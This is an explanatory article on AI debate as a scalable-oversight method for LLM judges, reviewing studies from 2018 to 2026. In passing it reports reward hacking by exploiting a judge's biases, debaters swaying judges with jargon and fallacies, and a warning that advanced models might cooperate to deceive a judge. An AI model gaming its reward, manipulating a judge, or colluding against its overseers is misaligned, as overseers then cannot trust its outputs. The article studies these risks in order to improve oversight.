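# Using debate to oversee language-model judges, and who should read the evidence

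## The judge, the debaters and the evidence

An LLM judge is a language model that decides which of two answers or claims is correct, or whether a single answer is acceptable. Developers use them because models now write far more text than people can review. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a team asks one model whether another model's output is good.

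Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call LLM judging the dominant way of evaluating language models, so a judge's verdicts largely determine which models look better than others. LLM judges are also used outside AI development. The AAAI conference, a large AI research meeting, added an LLM judge to its reviewers for 2026, with mixed results according to *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025).

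In training, the verdict becomes the reward. A model under reinforcement learning produces an answer, receives a number for it, and shifts towards answers that earn higher numbers. A program can supply the number when the task is arithmetic or code. For open-ended tasks in medicine or science, among the fields that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, developers instead write a rubric of criteria, have an LLM judge grade each one, and pay out the weighted share that the answer satisfies. A formula in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows where the trouble starts:

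judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many answers. Bias, such as a preference for length or flattery, does not, and a model can raise its score by exploiting it without improving its answers. To check for this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model every 20 training steps with two judges, the one that supplied the reward and a stronger one from another model family. The two scores diverged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

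Judges' verdicts are less reliable than the headline figures suggest. Norman and colleagues put 21 judges from nine providers through about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert human preferences, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and perfect agreement scores 1. Two widely used judges gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but strongly favoured the answer in a particular position. The best judges in the study had almost none of this bias, but a newer or stronger model does not necessarily avoid it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

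### What the judge reads

Even a good judge can fail if it doesn't have the document it needs to reach the right verdict.

In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a trial report supports the claim that a drug works. The report is 6,000 tokens long, or perhaps 4,500 words (a token is a word or part of one). According to the abstract, the drug works, but a table near the end shows that most of the patients who dropped out were in the treated group. If they left because the drug made them ill or didn't help, the results from the remaining patients make it look better than it is. The result may still hold if they left for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

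In direct judging, the judge decides without arguments from other models. The judge may be blind or informed. A blind judge reads the claim but not the source material on which the right verdict depends, which here is the report. An informed judge reads both. These terms describe what the system shows the model, so the same model can be blind in one system and informed in another.

Many deployed judges receive only part of the evidence, or none of it. Kumar and colleagues note that general-purpose judges receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer. Checks on summaries and on answers drawn from retrieved documents also include the source. But standard templates have no place for the policy the system had to follow or the tools it called.

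In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an answer, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong all three times it was tested. When Kumar and colleagues added the passages, the same judge caught the error. A more capable judge could not have detected the error from the reply alone, because the reply would read the same whether or not the passages contained an answer. General knowledge helps somewhat, but a judge with a rough idea of building costs can still only guess what the passages contained. Similarly, in the dropout example, a blind judge may have learned that trials often lose patients, but it cannot tell which group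 lost them in this trial.

Other models can partly fill the gap by arguing in front of the judge. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer without an opponent. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides after reading the transcript of their speeches. A debate opponent has a strong reason to bring up the late table, which a consultant arguing that the report supports the claim has no reason to mention.

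Studies differ in who chooses the side each model argues. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. They also ran "open" versions in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer it had chosen. Elasky and colleagues gave both models a choice in proposer-critic debate, where one model gives an answer and a second chooses whether to agree or disagree with it before the judge decides. They worried that making a consultant defend an answer it would never have given makes consultancy look worse than it is, and so makes debate look better by comparison.

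### The 2018 proposal

Debate as a way of supervising AI goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, intended to be human, then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as possible. After training, nobody needs to run the debate, because its purpose was to shape the answers.

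The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep a false account consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If that is so, honesty is the winning strategy, and two agents trained against each other should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither agent has to lie, because both choose their own answers and may give the same one. In many later experiments, by contrast, the debaters are assigned a side.

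The debates can be short because they follow one line of argument. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob disagree about where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. Each debater picks the strongest reply available instead of listing the merits of every destination, so if an answer survives this exchange, there is some reason to think it would survive the others they could have had.

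Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they demand, to explain how a limited judge could decide questions it could not solve. The judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a stronger agent supplies a candidate solution x and H only has to check it, H can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), that is, if some x passes the check. If an opponent can then attack x with any objection y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x must survive every y. If the number of alternating moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide the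 problems in PSPACE, which covers every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Counting the primes below 2ⁿ is an example. The judge could never test all those numbers, so Alice states the total and the total for the lower half of the range. If her overall total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob names the false quarter, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Until then, the judge only adds and subtracts. The argument requires perfect play from both sides, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

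"AI Safety via Debate" acknowledges that much remains open. Its own evidence came from a toy game in which agents revealed pixels of an image to a weak classifier. Judges may simply keep their existing beliefs. Some verdicts depend on weighing many lines of evidence together, and a debate that focuses on one may neglect the others. The material that debaters reveal must also be genuine, since arguing over a coin toss is useless if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

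Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the assumption with human judges. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit judges' biases by adding jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a strong early framing. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). They had kept only rewritten speeches that swayed at least one LLM judge beforehand, so the manipulation in ordinary debates may be weaker, and no single technique had a statistically significant effect. The finding shows that these techniques can help a debater win even when it is wrong, and a model trained to win will learn whatever helps it win. It doesn't show that dishonest debaters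 beat honest ones, since honest debaters can use jargon too.

### Helping a judge, testing a judge, and panels that vote

Two models argue and a third decides: researchers use this apparatus for two purposes that are easy to confuse.

One use of debate is to help a weak judge supervise stronger models, a problem known as scalable oversight. It succeeds if the judge becomes more accurate. In 2018 no language model was good enough for the job, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, so that they would know more than the judge rather than reason better. Much of the later work did the same. This is a limitation, because a debater that has read a document the judge has not is a poor model of one that reasons better than the judge. Irving himself asked, in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, along which dimension the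 debaters know more.

The other purpose is to find out how reliable the judge is. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis did this for law in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. According to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), they had AI advocates argue real appeal cases before an AI judge and varied which model took which side. Across 20 configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and more than 90% in the most lopsided pairings. These figures measure how much good advocacy sways the judge, but not whether it sways the judge towards the right result.

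Debate can be used to help a judge or to test judges, and a result for one purpose does not transfer to the other. A judge that ignores both debaters is impossible to manipulate but gains nothing from the debate. A judge that always follows the better speaker looks excellent as long as that speaker is honest. To help a judge, researchers keep the judge fixed and compare arrangements, such as direct judging and debate. To test judges, they do better to keep the arguments fixed by giving several judges the same static transcripts, which are produced without the judge's participation.

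"Multi-agent debate" often refers to a different setup, in which several models discuss a question and then converge on an answer or take a majority vote. No model is assigned to argue against the others, and there is no separate judge. Voting helps when the voters make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, vote with itself on a benchmark of deliberately tricky answer pairs. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time.

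Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds. When they paired the same small model with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 31.7 points between the first verdict and the last. They don't attribute this gain to the discussion, because their code counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. The stronger model scored 90% on the benchmark alone, so the pair may also have simply settled on GLM-5.1's verdicts.

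### Hidden evidence, contested evidence and four arrangements

Hidden evidence is source material that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The system's designer controls this access. Contested evidence is source material whose reliability, meaning or relevance the two sides dispute, whether or not the judge can see it. Giving the judge the document may not settle the dispute.

A judge who can't see the trial report can still learn which group lost more patients from a single quotation of its table, and the debaters have little to dispute. A program can check that the quotation matches the report word for word, which makes it a verified quote, but the match proves only that the words are in the report. The debaters can still disagree about whether the dropouts undermine the result, even if both quote the same table accurately. One argues that the patients who left were those the drug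 had failed, and the other that their leaving had nothing to do with treatment. Liu and colleagues' detective stories combine hidden evidence with disputed interpretation, since the judges had not read the story and the debaters drew rival conclusions from facts that neither could invent.

For the trial report, a designer can choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reads the report | How the dropout table can reach the judge |
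|---|---|---|
| Direct judging, blind judge | Nobody | It cannot |
| Direct judging, informed judge | The judge | The judge notices it while reading |
| Debate, blind judge | The two debaters | A debater quotes or describes it |
| Debate, informed judge | The debaters and the judge | The judge notices it, or a debater points to it |

If nobody reads the evidence, the judge has to rely on general knowledge. Few people would choose this for a real decision, but experimenters need it as a baseline to measure how often the judge is right without the evidence. Kenton and colleagues call this condition "QA without article" and compare it with "QA with article", in which the judge reads the article.

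An informed judge working alone has every fact it needs, and can still go wrong by trusting the abstract and passing over the table.

If only the debaters read the report, the judge depends on them for both the table and its context, such as how many patients dropped out in all and whether the report gives their reasons. A debater may leave out whatever hurts its side. The judge relies on the opponent to point out such omissions, since the opponent has read the same pages and is trying to win.

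Once all three have the report, the debaters have no facts that the judge lacks. They can still help by directing the judge's attention to the late table and arguing over what it means, and the judge can check each account against the report. Elasky and colleagues study a similar arrangement with programming problems and logic puzzles, where the judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer, and the critic helps by finding the flaw.

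## Judging directly or judging after a debate

The obvious first test is to give the judge the trial report and ask for a verdict without a debate. The resulting score measures only the judge. After a debate, a wrong verdict could be the fault of the judge or the debaters. For example, the honest side may not have mentioned the dropout table, or the judge may have ignored it. Better debaters might therefore raise the score even if the judge stays the same.

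Direct judging is also the baseline that a debate has to beat. If a judge is right 80% of the time alone and 80% of the time after reading two debaters' arguments, the debate used extra compute without improving accuracy. Most judges already work directly, since rubric graders and answer checkers score an answer without reading anyone else's arguments. This takes little compute because one model reads the case once and answers.

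### A judge that applies the same rule in two ways

Direct judging can expose faults that a debate would obscure. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge applies a rule the same way on its own and in a long list. The Princeton group took 57 rules from a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and collected 500 exchanges between users and AI systems. Six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, then decided whether each response broke the rules, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure".

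The researchers ran each judge in two ways. In one, the judge received all 57 rules at once and gave a verdict on each rule, then an overall verdict. In the other, it received the rules one at a time, in separate calls. The researchers made every call five times because the same model's answer can vary between runs.

To compare the two, they counted "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, so the overall verdict on an exchange should equal the highest of the verdicts on single rules:

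overall verdict = max(verdict on rule 1, …, verdict on rule 57)

The inconsistency rate is the share of exchanges where this equation fails. In one such exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old and wanted no lecture about consulting doctors. The response gave doses and said it would probably try the drug for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it saw the whole list.

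Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules produced a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", where leniency does little harm. But all six judges were also more lenient about a rule against a model pursuing objectives other than those it was given. As the list grew from two rules to 57, the inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% to 40–80%.

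The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the single-rule verdicts they had given in the same call, so the difference must come from how they read each rule when it appears alongside others, not from how they combined their verdicts.

The Model Spec has no answer key, so these results show that judges contradict themselves, but not which of their verdicts is right. Some of the growth with list size may also come from errors accumulating across rules. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of faultless responses each time it saw a single rule, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 68% of faultless responses at least once over 57 rules. The lenient overall verdict would then be the better one. The shifts on individual rules don't depend on this accumulation, though a judge may still be too strict when it sees a rule alone.

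Liao and colleagues tried several remedies. Instructions were unreliable. Telling the judge to write out a verdict on every rule lowered inconsistency for three judges but raised it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, when its overall verdict agreed with the one its separate verdicts implied, and inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on exchanges it had not trained on. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it had not reached agreement by giving up its stricter readings. The researchers could equally have trained it to match its separate verdicts to its overall one, so a developer has to decide which reading to trust.

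The researchers also kept the judge fixed and rewrote the rules. In their RuleForge system, one model amends the rules while another looks for exchanges where the amended rules are still ambiguous. The two best rewrites changed 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges from inconsistent to consistent, and changed 4.0% from consistent to inconsistent. Both rewrites added rules about which rules take precedence. Ranking the rules does not always improve consistency by itself. When the researchers restored the Model Spec's own five-level ranking, three judges became more consistent and two became less consistent.

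Disagreement between judges is just as easy to measure this way. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes panels of judges applying 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. It reports that on 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. A team that finds this much disagreement over its own rules should probably rewrite them before paying for debates about them.

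### What debaters could add

In the melatonin case, an opponent looking for a violation would surely have pointed to the rule on regulated advice. That would have hidden the judge's weakness from anyone trying to measure it, but might well have produced a better verdict. A judge working alone has to notice every flaw unprompted, which is usually harder than checking a flaw somebody else has found. A blind judge also depends on others for the evidence.

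Persuasive answers are another reason to give a model an opponent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) argues that a weak judge may struggle to verify a very persuasive model's claims, and that a debate may expose the model's inconsistencies. A commenter on Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), an online essay about alternatives to debate, gives a mathematical example. A model can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge may accept either argument when reading it alone, but a judge who reads both has to choose between them and can look for the step where they disagree.

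All this assumes that the opponent will actually argue against the other debater, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. A second assumption is that the judge can follow the argument well enough to benefit from it, and there is experimental evidence for that.

### The 2024 comparison

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the main head-to-head test and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the results show how the arrangements compared for the judges of that time but are a poor guide to how accurate a current judge would be.

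The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. Every question had two possible answers. In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not: QuALITY, with questions about stories about 5,000 tokens long; BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which an expert's explanation of the correct answer served as the article. In five "closed" tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw: general exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8KQA), synthetic logic problems (PrOntoQA), questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and GPQA without the explanation. The "multimodal" task, MMMU, added images that everyone could see.

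Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols: direct judging with and without the article, consultancy and debate with assigned sides, and the open versions of both. By default, debates ran for three rounds with a limit of 150 words a turn. The debater model wrote four drafts of each speech and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. On extractive tasks, the judge could see which quotes were verified.

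The table gives the results for assigned sides. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two arrangements were equally good. The researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

| Tasks | Hidden from the judge | Debate against consultancy | Debate against direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (3) | The article | Debate better | Better than a blind judge, except with Gemma 7B, where it made no difference; worse than an informed judge with every model |
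| Closed (5) | Nothing | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no significant difference with Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1); worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Multimodal (1) | Nothing | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) with Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge that could read images |

So debate helped most judges who lacked the article. This agrees with an earlier experiment on QuALITY by Khan and colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine, LLM judges in that experiment were right 76% of the time after debates between models trained to persuade, and 54% of the time without debate. But every judge in the 2024 comparison did best by reading the article itself, even when the judge was a weak model and the two debaters were stronger.

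The comparison somewhat favored the informed judge because the articles were short enough to read in one go, and the one for GPQA contained an explicit explanation of the correct answer. A judge given thousands of pages, or a misleading document, might need more help. Still, for a document the size of the trial report, the result is a strong reason to show the judge the document before considering debaters.

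The evidence for debate is limited when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5's results show little about supervising stronger models because it was judging copies of itself. For the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, they see either a small benefit or none. GPT-3.5's gain is the only statistically significant one among the four judges. If debate made no difference to any of them, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to the case where the judge can see everything.

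Changes to the debates made little difference. One round did about as well as three, and using the debater's first draft did about as well as picking the best of four. The result for rounds counts slightly against the theory that rebuttal is what exposes false answers, since a single round of simultaneous speeches contains no rebuttal.

Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they won, much as chess players are rated, and found that judges tended to be modestly more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The effect was clearer on extractive tasks, where the judge depends on the debaters for its facts, than on closed ones. A judge's score after debate on extractive tasks therefore partly reflects the debaters' skill, so measuring the judge's own ability also requires testing it alone.

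They also read 24 closed-task debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve were logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in its opponent's case. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA. In half of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in whatever way suited its answer. The sample is small and contains only failures, but it does show that an honest debater can point out the flaw and still lose because the judge doesn't recognise it.

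### When the models choose their own side

Debate did better than consultancy on every task, which is unsurprising because a judge that always believes a randomly assigned consultant scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, where people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

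Roger had proposed open consultancy as a stronger rival. The expert picks a side, argues for it, and earns a reward according to how convincing the judge finds the argument. An expert that wants the reward and knows how convincing each side's best argument is will argue for the correct answer whenever that answer has the more convincing argument. This holds even if the expert would rather deceive the judge, as long as training has made it put the reward first. After training, the user takes the answer the expert picks.

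Open consultancy could sometimes even beat debate. Roger imagines a judge who understands only Spanish and experts who don't know this. The judge can only guess when the quotes are in another language, so if few quotes are in Spanish, the judge's accuracy after a debate is close to 50%. In open consultancy, the expert chooses its side and does best to argue for the truth every time, in case the judge can read the quotes.

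The weak point is the assumption that c exceeds w. The commenter who gave the √3 example objected that nothing guarantees this when there is no opponent to expose the false proof. How convincing an argument is depends partly on the protocol, and if the false answer is easier to argue convincingly, an open consultant will choose it. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable models, but thought it was unclear on which tasks this would start to matter.

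A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments defended random assignment on other grounds. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with it, without supervising anything. Random assignment starts every judge at 50%, which makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each protocol. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with open debate. That seems right for research into how debate works, but someone who only wants correct verdicts has no reason to handicap the consultant and needs to know whether debate beats the best simpler option.

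Kenton and colleagues did compare the open versions, using existing transcripts instead of generating new arguments. For consultancy, they kept the transcripts in which the consultant argued for the answer its model would have chosen by itself. In debates, they labelled the debater on that side the "protagonist". The model's chosen answer was correct for 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones.

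Judges believed open consultants about equally often whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting a protagonist who was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting one who was right. Because the chosen answers were mostly right, open debate did not improve overall accuracy. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and on closed tasks the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

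As a hypothetical example, suppose the chosen answer is correct in 88 of 100 cases. A judge that always agrees gets 88 verdicts right but catches none of the 12 errors. If the judge instead hears an opponent first, and then accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, it gets about 85 verdicts right and catches six errors. Always agreeing is better for getting the most correct verdicts, but the debate may be worth having when the verdicts are used as a reward in training, where false approvals do the most harm.

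In a comment on Kenton and colleagues, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, and said nobody should expect it to catch the model's mistakes. He also noted that the experiment did not answer his main question, because the researchers had not trained a consultant to be convincing and then watched which side it chose.

### Were the judges trained for the wrong job?

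Developers fine-tune models largely to answer questions, and use question-answering benchmarks to choose between fine-tuning methods. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their results may have been disappointing because models are less used to weighing two opposing speeches. If so, the comparison favoured direct judging, and a judge trained on debates might do better.

The results on the logic problems fit this explanation, since the judge often saw the right objection and failed to use it. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the judge was bad at logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares weaker models with human judges, who have not been fine-tuned on benchmarks. People gained from debate and the weaker models did not. Accuracy did not improve when judges heard one expert argue for one answer (51.25% before, 48.75% after). The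 human gain is what we would expect if the reply is right. But people differ from weak models in many ways besides fine-tuning, and may just be better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

Some of the 2024 results count against the reply. Three of the four judges gained from debate when they lacked the article, so the format did not stop them from using what they read. Giving judges six worked examples, a simple way to familiarize them with the task, brought no significant improvement. Asking them to reason before answering either made no difference or made them worse. Six examples are a poor substitute for training, however. Kenton and colleagues mention promising results that Ansh Radhakrishnan reported in 2023 from training both debaters and judge, but those were on QuALITY, where the judge lacks the text and debate helps even without training.

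The reply is therefore plausible but unproven. A fair test would be to fine-tune one copy of a judge on debates and another on the same questions without debates, then compare them on new questions where nothing is hidden from the judge. Until such a test shows a gain, a team using an off-the-shelf judge should expect it to behave like the ones Kenton and colleagues tested, and should check whether it does.

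### Questions to answer before adding debaters

- Can the judge read the evidence itself? If the document fits into its input and nothing forbids showing it, an informed judge working alone is the first thing to test.
- What kind of mistakes does the judge make alone? This takes a set of cases with known answers and some patient reading. Debaters can supply a missing fact or point to an overlooked table. They can't do much for a judge that hears the right objection and fails to understand it.
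- Would a change to the instructions fix the problem? A judge that goes easy on a rule in a list of 57 may need a shorter list, or a clear statement of which rules come first.
- Is it worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one? Overall accuracy treats them alike, and open debate and open consultancy differ mainly in which of the two they produce.
- Does debate beat a single model that chooses its own answer and defends it? Beating a consultant with a randomly assigned side is too easy.
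- Why not let the debaters' model be the judge? In 2024, the strongest model was also the best judge. If a team trusts that model, asking it directly is simpler than having it argue in front of a weaker one. Debate makes more sense when the team doesn't trust it, or when a weaker model or a person has to make the decision.

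## How debaters bring hidden evidence to the judge

In the 2024 comparison, debate helped most clearly on tasks where the judge could not read the article. Debate can help there only if one of the debaters finds the few sentences, among several thousand words, that settle the question, and shows them to the judge. The experiments on this share a basic procedure but differ in who speaks when, how much a debater may quote and how long the debate lasts.

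### The procedure step by step

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the procedure in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most plausible, and assigned one to each debater. The debaters got nearly identical instructions and weren't told whether their answers were correct. Khan and colleagues warn against telling a model that it is defending a wrong answer, because it then tends to concede. If debaters always conceded when assigned the wrong answer, the judge would get a perfect score in the experiment, but that wouldn't help with later questions whose answers the debaters don't know either.

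Both debaters then read the whole story, about 7,000 tokens on average. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write.

The debaters write their speeches simultaneously. In each round they can see the earlier rounds but not what the opponent is writing now, so neither has the last word. Taking turns gives an advantage to whoever goes second. In the 2018 pixel experiment, where the agents took turns, the honest agent won 86.7% of the four-pixel games when it moved second and 83.8% when it moved first. The drawback of simultaneous speeches is that debaters can't reply to an argument until the next round.

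In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used simultaneous opening speeches followed by alternating turns. Their debaters were people, and the one defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both were finished. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes a simpler version in which each model writes one speech and never sees the other's. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

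Speeches need a length limit because LLM judges prefer longer arguments, even when they are worse. Khan and colleagues asked for about 100 words and discarded any draft outside the range of 70 to 150. They allowed a consultant 300 words a round, so the judge read up to 900 words in both debate and consultancy.

Quotations may need a separate limit, since debaters who can quote freely could show the judge the entire story. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Radhakrishnan set no limit and found that the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training.

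Next, a program checks the quotes that debaters have marked with tags. It searches the story for each quote, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quote verified if it finds an exact match. Otherwise it labels the quote unverified, even if the debater got only one word wrong by accident. It does not check untagged quotes. The opponent sees the labels in the next round. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotes, but LLM judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

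Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotes contribute. Judges did worse when debaters could only argue and best when debaters could only quote, so the arguments, on balance, helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because a debate made only of quotes is unnatural for people to read. That reason doesn't apply to a team whose judge is a language model, so it could try quotes alone.

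Three rounds let a debater make its case, criticise the opponent's, and answer the criticism of its own. But LLM judges in this experiment were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, and charged for each extra round:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives the correct answer 50% without asking for another round scores −1. One who reaches 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, and one who gives the correct answer only 5% scores below −4. Under this rule, judges do best by reporting what they believe.

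Judges could also question the debaters between rounds about points they were unsure of. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, while LLM judges were less accurate when a model asked the questions. Leaving questions out also produces static transcripts, which a team can reuse to test other judges.

Finally, the judge chooses an answer or gives a probability for each. Khan and colleagues had their LLM judges read every transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, because the judges favoured certain positions.

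### Why a debater would supply what the other left out

The judge relies on each debater to expose details the other leaves out. Irving and colleagues hoped training would lead both debaters to look for these details.

A debater's ability to quote evidence can inform the judge even if the debater never quotes it. In another game that Irving and colleagues describe, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge one pixel. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob could win by revealing that spot if it were not green, so if he doesn't, the judge can infer that it is. The argument then moves on to whether the spot is an eye or a blade of grass.

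Michael and colleagues found signs of this in their text debates. Two human debaters together quoted about 362 characters of new text per round, while a human consultant quoted 402, yet judges were more accurate after the debates. They argue this is because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent doesn't dispute it. A consultant has no opponent, so they have to rely heavily on quotation. When a consultant mentions no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

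Suppose the correct verdict is that the trial report does not support the claim that the drug works. The table late in the report shows that 38 of 200 treated patients dropped out, compared with 9 of 200 on placebo. According to a footnote, most of the dropouts in the treated group were due to side effects. Debater A defends the claim and debater B attacks it.

In one version of the debate, A opens by quoting the abstract's finding that patients who finished the treatment improved more than those on placebo. B opens with the two figures from the table. The program verifies both quotes. In the second round, A replies that people leave trials for many reasons, and B quotes the footnote. A could still defend its case by quoting a passage showing that the result holds even if every dropout counts as a failure. A quotes no such passage in the third round. Since A has read the whole report and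 quoting one would help it win, the report probably doesn't contain one. The judge can reach the right verdict after seeing perhaps 60 words of the report.

In the other version, B overlooks the table. It quotes a sentence about the 12-week follow-up and argues that the benefit might not last. A replies that the claim is about whether the drug works, not for how long, and quotes the abstract. Every quote is again genuine, and the judge sides with A. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the table exists, so a more capable judge would probably have been wrong too. It might even have been more confident, reasoning that B would have raised a stronger objection if the report had contained one, but the reliability of that inference depends on how well B searched the report.

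### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

In the first experiment, which used no text, Irving and colleagues showed an image of a handwritten digit to two agents but not to the judge. One agent named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from random pixels, picked whichever of the two digits it judged more likely.

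With four random pixels, the judge recognised 48.2% of the digits. When the agents chose the pixels, the honest one won on 85.2% of the images. With six pixels, the figures were 59.4% and 88.9%. The honest agent's win rates depended on the liar naming its digit at the start. If any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent won only 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. Fixing the two answers before a text debate likewise stops a debater from changing its story to fit whatever evidence comes out.

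The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let agents reveal only pixels belonging to the digit. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest agent would have had to show the blank space where the 8 has another stroke. A verified quote has the same limitation because it can't show what is missing from a document.

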